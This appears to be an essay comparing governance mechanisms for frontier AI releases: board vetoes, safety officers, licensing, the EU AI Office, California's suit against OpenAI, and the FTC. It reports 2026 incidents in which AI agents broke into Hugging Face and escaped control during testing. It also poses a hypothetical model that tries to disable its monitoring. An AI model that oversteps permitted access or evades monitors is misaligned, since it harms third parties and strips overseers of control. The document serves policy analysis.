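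Illinois avoids this by exempting companies below its revenue threshold. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a start-up with few customers could still build a very capable model. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by capability, as systems no more than a year behind the best. Combining that definition with a revenue-based levy would let auditors examine a small company's dangerous model without making the company pay the full cost.

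## Bodies that could stop or change a company's decision

An auditor could correctly report that a developer's monitoring misses half of the dangerous things its models do, and the developer could still publish whatever summary the law requires and release its next model on schedule. The finding matters only if it reaches someone who is able and willing to act on it. Brundage and colleagues want full, unredacted audit reports to go to a company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, but auditors have no say in what those recipients then do.

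Proposals for a body that could stop or change a company's decision differ mainly in who would hold that power. A board committee sits inside the company and can learn a lot before a release, but it depends on the company's owners. A public regulator is independent of the owners but usually knows less. Courts can compel documents and sworn testimony, but they rarely get involved until something has gone wrong.

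### Vetoes, safety officers and internal audit

The simplest internal check is a board safety committee that must approve in writing any model above some level of capability before the company releases it. It matters whether the launch has to wait if the committee doesn't respond. If the launch goes ahead unless the committee objects, executives can send it a 200-page report on Friday and launch on Monday. Making the launch wait for approval gives them a good reason to send the report early.

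OpenAI's published framework lets the board's Safety and Security Committee review release decisions and lets the board reverse them, but it doesn't say that the committee can block a release. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 after OpenAI signed a binding agreement to keep an internal committee that reviews each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Delaware's attorney general, who cleared the same restructuring, said the Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds allowed it. Outsiders don't know whether the committee has ever used this power or threatened to.

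A committee can keep its formal veto and still be unable to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and many had been about to sell shares at a high valuation. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The dispute was about Altman's candour with the board, and the board explained its decision poorly. It might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had pointed to a specific danger in a specific model. Still, any committee that blocks a valuable release has to expect similar pressure.

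Share ownership can give directors a financial reason to vote against delays. If a director holds $10 million in shares and a three-month delay would lower their value by 5%, voting for the delay costs that director $500,000. Paying directors flat fees instead of shares would remove this incentive, and fixed terms would make it harder to replace a director because of a vote. Shareholders may also be able to change the oversight body itself. At Anthropic, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can alter the Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, so the trustees' independence depends on shareholders continuing to accept it.

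A committee also needs to hear about problems from someone other than the executives who want to launch. US rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis require the chief risk officer of a large bank to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. An AI company could give its safety officer the same reporting line and let the board hire the officer, set their pay and decide whether to dismiss them. The arrangement achieves little if the chief executive controls the officer's budget or edits the reports, or if the officer is a co-founder with a large stake in the company.

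Internal audit is a separate function whose staff check whether others in the company did what they were supposed to do and report the results to the board. They don't build or release models themselves. Jonas Schuett of GovAI has argued that frontier developers need such a function because boards otherwise struggle to learn whether risk management works. An internal auditor listing every way to reach Anthropic's models without filters might have found the contractor platforms well before eleven months had passed.

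Internal auditors can't stop a release, but they can make a veto much more useful. If a committee learns of 40% of serious problems and acts on three quarters of those, it stops 30% of all serious problems. If better auditing raises the share it learns of to 80%, and it still acts on three quarters, it stops 60%.

A company can usually abolish a committee, officer's post or audit team that it created voluntarily. OpenAI's agreement with California is stronger than a policy on a website because a public official can go to court if the company breaks it.

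### Licensing and resident inspectors

Under a licensing system, a developer needs a regulator's approval before it trains or releases certain models. The developer has to show that its precautions are good enough, whereas under an ordinary safety law the regulator has to show that they aren't.

This difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose companies want to release 20 models in a year, two of which are dangerous, and the regulator has time to examine only ten, including one of the dangerous ones. If companies can release models unless the regulator objects, the other dangerous model reaches the public unexamined. If they need approval first, that model is delayed along with nine harmless ones. Which outcome is worse depends on how much harm the dangerous model would do.

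Licensing only releases would miss much of what went wrong in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a regulator that looked only at finished products would have had no reason to get involved. A licence to train could set conditions from the beginning on how a company contains and monitors its models. But nobody knows before training what a model will be able to do, so the regulator would have to use a proxy such as computing power, and would sometimes burden projects that turn out to be harmless.

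Resident inspectors would help with the internal stages. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant and limits how long each can stay at one site, so they don't become too close to the staff. An inspector at an AI company could do much of what METR's team does at Anthropic, but the company couldn't end the arrangement, and the inspector's agency could have legal power to order changes.

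Neither California nor the European Union requires approval before a release. Both let developers go ahead and give public authorities some power to respond.

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its powers become more intrusive in stages:

- It can demand documents and other information. Each demand must have a stated legal basis, purpose and deadline.
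- It can evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient, or if its panel of independent scientists formally warns of a systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
- It can ask a provider to comply with its obligations, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page.

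A provider that refuses these measures can face a fine, even though the Act uses the word "request". Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, 3% is €1.5 billion.

So far the AI Office has publicly used only the first of these powers. In late August it sent its first requests to developers of advanced models, asking about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It then turned to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. The office sent both companies more questions on 6 November.

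Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as required but that she still lacked a full picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. She also said that the Act requires outside testing of very capable models, a stricter reading than NPR had reported.

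Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected the European Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies have a plausible legal defence. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Constantin that this exemption covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Both readings are reasonable. The exemption exists so that developers can experiment without a regulator's permission, but its drafters probably weren't thinking of experiments that lead to break-ins at other companies. If the exemption applies, the AI Office will have little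 power over the stage at which the most serious known incidents took place.

Its power over the market is also limited. A company that withdraws a model from Europe can keep using it in California, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers.

### California's powers and its suit against OpenAI

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek penalties, and no official can block a release. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes, so it could easily pay a single fine, though few companies would welcome a public finding that they had broken their own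 safety rules.

Bonta's first lawsuit over the break-ins, filed against OpenAI in a San Francisco state court on 16 November 2026, relies on more general laws. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also claims that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

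No court has ruled on these allegations. Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents". That figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It isn't a count of confirmed cyberattacks. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI company had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

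The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. If it counted each misled customer as a violation, the total could be much larger. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct and to test its models safely.

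That order could matter more than the money, because it would give the judge continuing authority over how OpenAI tests its models. But it would still come after the attack that prompted the suit. Courts generally need a past violation or strong evidence that one is coming, and an outsider who suspects that an unreleased model is dangerous seldom has either. Liability can make companies careful in advance, but only to the extent that they expect victims to find out what happened, prove the cause and collect damages.

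Even a state attorney general can have trouble finding out what happened at an AI company. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in the autumn. When the office later sued, it said the full scope of the problem was unknown because OpenAI hadn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. A lawsuit gives the state stronger tools for getting answers, since a judge can punish a party that withholds evidence.

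### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, notes that the FTC didn't say at the time whether it had found any violations. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the FTC wants documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and reportedly plans to question top executives.

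The FTC usually asks whether a company misled or unfairly harmed consumers, so a developer that was honest about taking a large risk might have less to fear from it than one that exaggerated a small precaution. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It typically negotiates an order that lasts up to 20 years and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order over privacy in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated the order. The regular outside assessments that the order required hadn't prevented the violations that the FTC later alleged.

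### Boeing and the aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, so the agency has the kind of power that supporters of AI licensing want. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017, the year before the first of the two crashes.

The FAA had long delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees, who decided on the agency's behalf whether parts met the rules, but Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, disclosed these figures and described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's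 own specialists.

The flight-control software involved in both crashes could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It was originally limited to moving part of the tail by 0.6 degrees. Boeing raised that limit to 2.5 degrees during development, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. An international panel convened by the FAA concluded in 2019 that the agency knew too little about the software to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The panel thought extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed sufficiently involved.

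The FAA had two separate problems. It depended on Boeing's expertise, so it missed a change it might have questioned. Its managers were also willing to overrule their own specialists, which looks more like capture, where officials gradually adopt the interests or outlook of the industry they regulate. Hiring more engineers would help with dependence but do little about capture if managers ignore their advice.

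The FAA also hesitated when it had the relevant evidence. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

Frontier AI companies have more discretion than Boeing did. The FAA wrote the safety standards and let Boeing employees check compliance, while AI developers mostly write their own thresholds and also check whether they meet them. An AI regulator that took its tests and staff from developers could easily become as dependent on them as the FAA was on Boeing, with weaker standards to enforce.

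Official inquiries are weak evidence that licensing doesn't work, because they study disasters and reveal little about the dangerous designs that a regulator quietly turned down. US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash between 2009 and 2025, under a system that relied heavily on delegation.

### Examiners inside banks

The record of resident bank examiners, to whom Anthropic likens METR's team, suggests that being in the building isn't enough.

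In 2012 traders at JPMorgan Chase's investment office in London lost at least $6.2 billion. The bank's main federal supervisor had about 65 examiners on site, more than ten times the size of METR's team at Anthropic, though a bank that large also gives examiners far more to look at. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the traders' portfolio had broken the bank's own risk limits more than 330 times in four months. The bank had left information about the trades out of its reports, and the examiners hadn't insisted on getting it or followed up on the warnings they did receive.

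Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, is almost the reverse case, because its supervisors had noticed many of its weaknesses but hadn't forced it to fix them quickly enough. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, counted 31 open supervisory findings at the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks. Supervisory staff told the reviewers about pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting.

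Capture may explain part of this. A study that the New York Fed commissioned about itself in 2009 found that examiners were too deferential to banks and staff were reluctant to voice disagreement. But an honest supervisor also has to choose between acting on weak evidence, which can damage a healthy company, and waiting for strong evidence, which may not come until the disaster happens.

One remedy is to decide in advance what will force the regulator to act. Since 1991, US law has required bank regulators to intervene when a bank's capital falls below set levels. If an AI model disables its monitoring, a law could similarly require the developer to suspend the model's internal use until an inspector agrees that it is safe to resume. Such triggers respond only to what they measure. Silicon Valley Bank's official capital ratios looked healthy until shortly before it collapsed, so the automatic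 rule didn't help.

### The case for leaving decisions with companies

The people who built a model know more about it than any official, including which tests are unreliable and which odd results were bugs. They can also often earn several times a government salary. Boeing's regulator struggled to keep up with a new version of an aircraft that had been flying since the 1960s. An AI regulator would have to understand systems that change every few months and that even their developers don't fully understand.

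Companies can also act faster than governments. OpenAI started withdrawing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users three days after releasing it, and a flaw in a cybersecurity filter may need fixing within hours. Governments can make emergencies worse by requiring approval. In February 2020, American laboratories had to wait for federal authorisation to use their own coronavirus tests, while the official test kits were faulty.

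Foreign competition makes delay riskier, since Anthropic's worry about pausing while others continue applies to countries too. Governments worried about falling behind may also resist one another's rules. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions further.

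The most troubling objection to giving a government the power to approve AI models is that officials could misuse it. They could hold up a licence until a company made its chatbot speak better of the president, or favour a politically loyal competitor. Enforcers' political independence is already an issue. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to a White House AI task force that Engadget describes as focused more on American industry's leadership than on regulation.

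Drug companies know their products better than regulators do but still need their approval, so knowing the most about a product doesn't settle who should approve it. The argument that companies need to act quickly applies mainly to fixes. A law could let companies tighten safeguards or withdraw a model immediately and require approval only for steps that increase risk. Some cases will be borderline, such as a patch that fixes one vulnerability and creates another, but most releases aren't emergencies.

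Competition is a good reason to apply the same rules to every model sold in a market, including foreign ones, as the EU does. Such rules don't help with models that a foreign company or army uses privately. How much a delay matters depends on its length and the company's lead. A two-week review is unlikely to decide an international race, but an open-ended one might.

No law can fully prevent political misuse of a regulator, but a law can make it harder by giving the regulator's leaders fixed terms, limiting the grounds for refusal to a short list, setting a deadline, and requiring reasons that a company can challenge in court. An official who wanted to punish a company for its chatbot's politics would then have to invent a safety reason and defend it before a judge. These protections also make the regulator slower and more cautious, which was part of the problem at Silicon Valley Bank. A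 country whose citizens fear the government more than AI companies could reasonably prefer strong boards and courts to licences.

### One disputed release under each arrangement

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model to the public on Monday. In 1,000 long test tasks, the model tried to switch off its monitoring three times. The safety staff want to delay the release by a month. The executives reply that the monitor caught all three attempts and that a competitor is about to launch.

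Catching three attempts is weak evidence that the monitor works. A monitor that missed 40% of attempts would still have a 22% chance of catching three in a row (0.6³). If customers ran a million such tasks a day and the model behaved as it did in the tests, it would make about 3,000 attempts a day, and that monitor would miss about 1,200 of them. But the executives could be right, since the monitor may be excellent and the tests may have provoked behaviour that customers would never see.

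| Arrangement | Who could stop Monday's release? | What evidence would they need? |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership decides, and the safety staff advise | The chief executive, or the board if it hears in time | Whatever persuades them |
| Board committee with a veto | The committee | Enough doubt to withhold approval |
| Safety officer who reports to the board | The board, which would hear the objection directly | Whatever persuades the board |
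| Internal audit | The board, if the auditors warn it | A sign that the company skipped a required step |
| Licence to release | The regulator | None of its own. The developer would have to show that the monitor works |
| Resident inspectors | Their agency, if the law lets it issue emergency orders | Probably test records and interviews that show a serious danger |
| EU AI Office | Probably nobody by Monday. It could restrict the model in Europe later | A breach of the Act, or an evaluation that raises serious concern |
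| SB 53 | Nobody. The attorney general could seek a penalty later | A broken framework or a prohibited false statement |
| Other California law | A judge, if the state learns of the dispute and asks for an urgent order | Strong evidence of unlawful conduct and likely harm |
| FTC | Probably nobody by Monday. It could seek an order later | A deceptive claim or an unfair practice |

The same three test results could therefore stop the release under a licensing system but have no legal effect under SB 53. A licensing regulator can refuse permission because the developer hasn't proved enough, whereas California would have to prove its own case, probably without having seen the tests.

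Combining arrangements would fill some of the gaps. A safety officer could tell the board committee about the dispute on Friday, and a resident inspector who attended the meeting could alert the agency if the committee gave in to the executives. But each extra body with a veto makes a mistaken delay more likely. If three bodies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, at least one will do so about 27% of the time.

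If the company cancels the public launch and gives the model to its own engineers instead, a release licence no longer applies, and the AI Office may have no clear authority. A board veto would help only if it covered internal use. The resident inspectors and safety staff would still be at the company.
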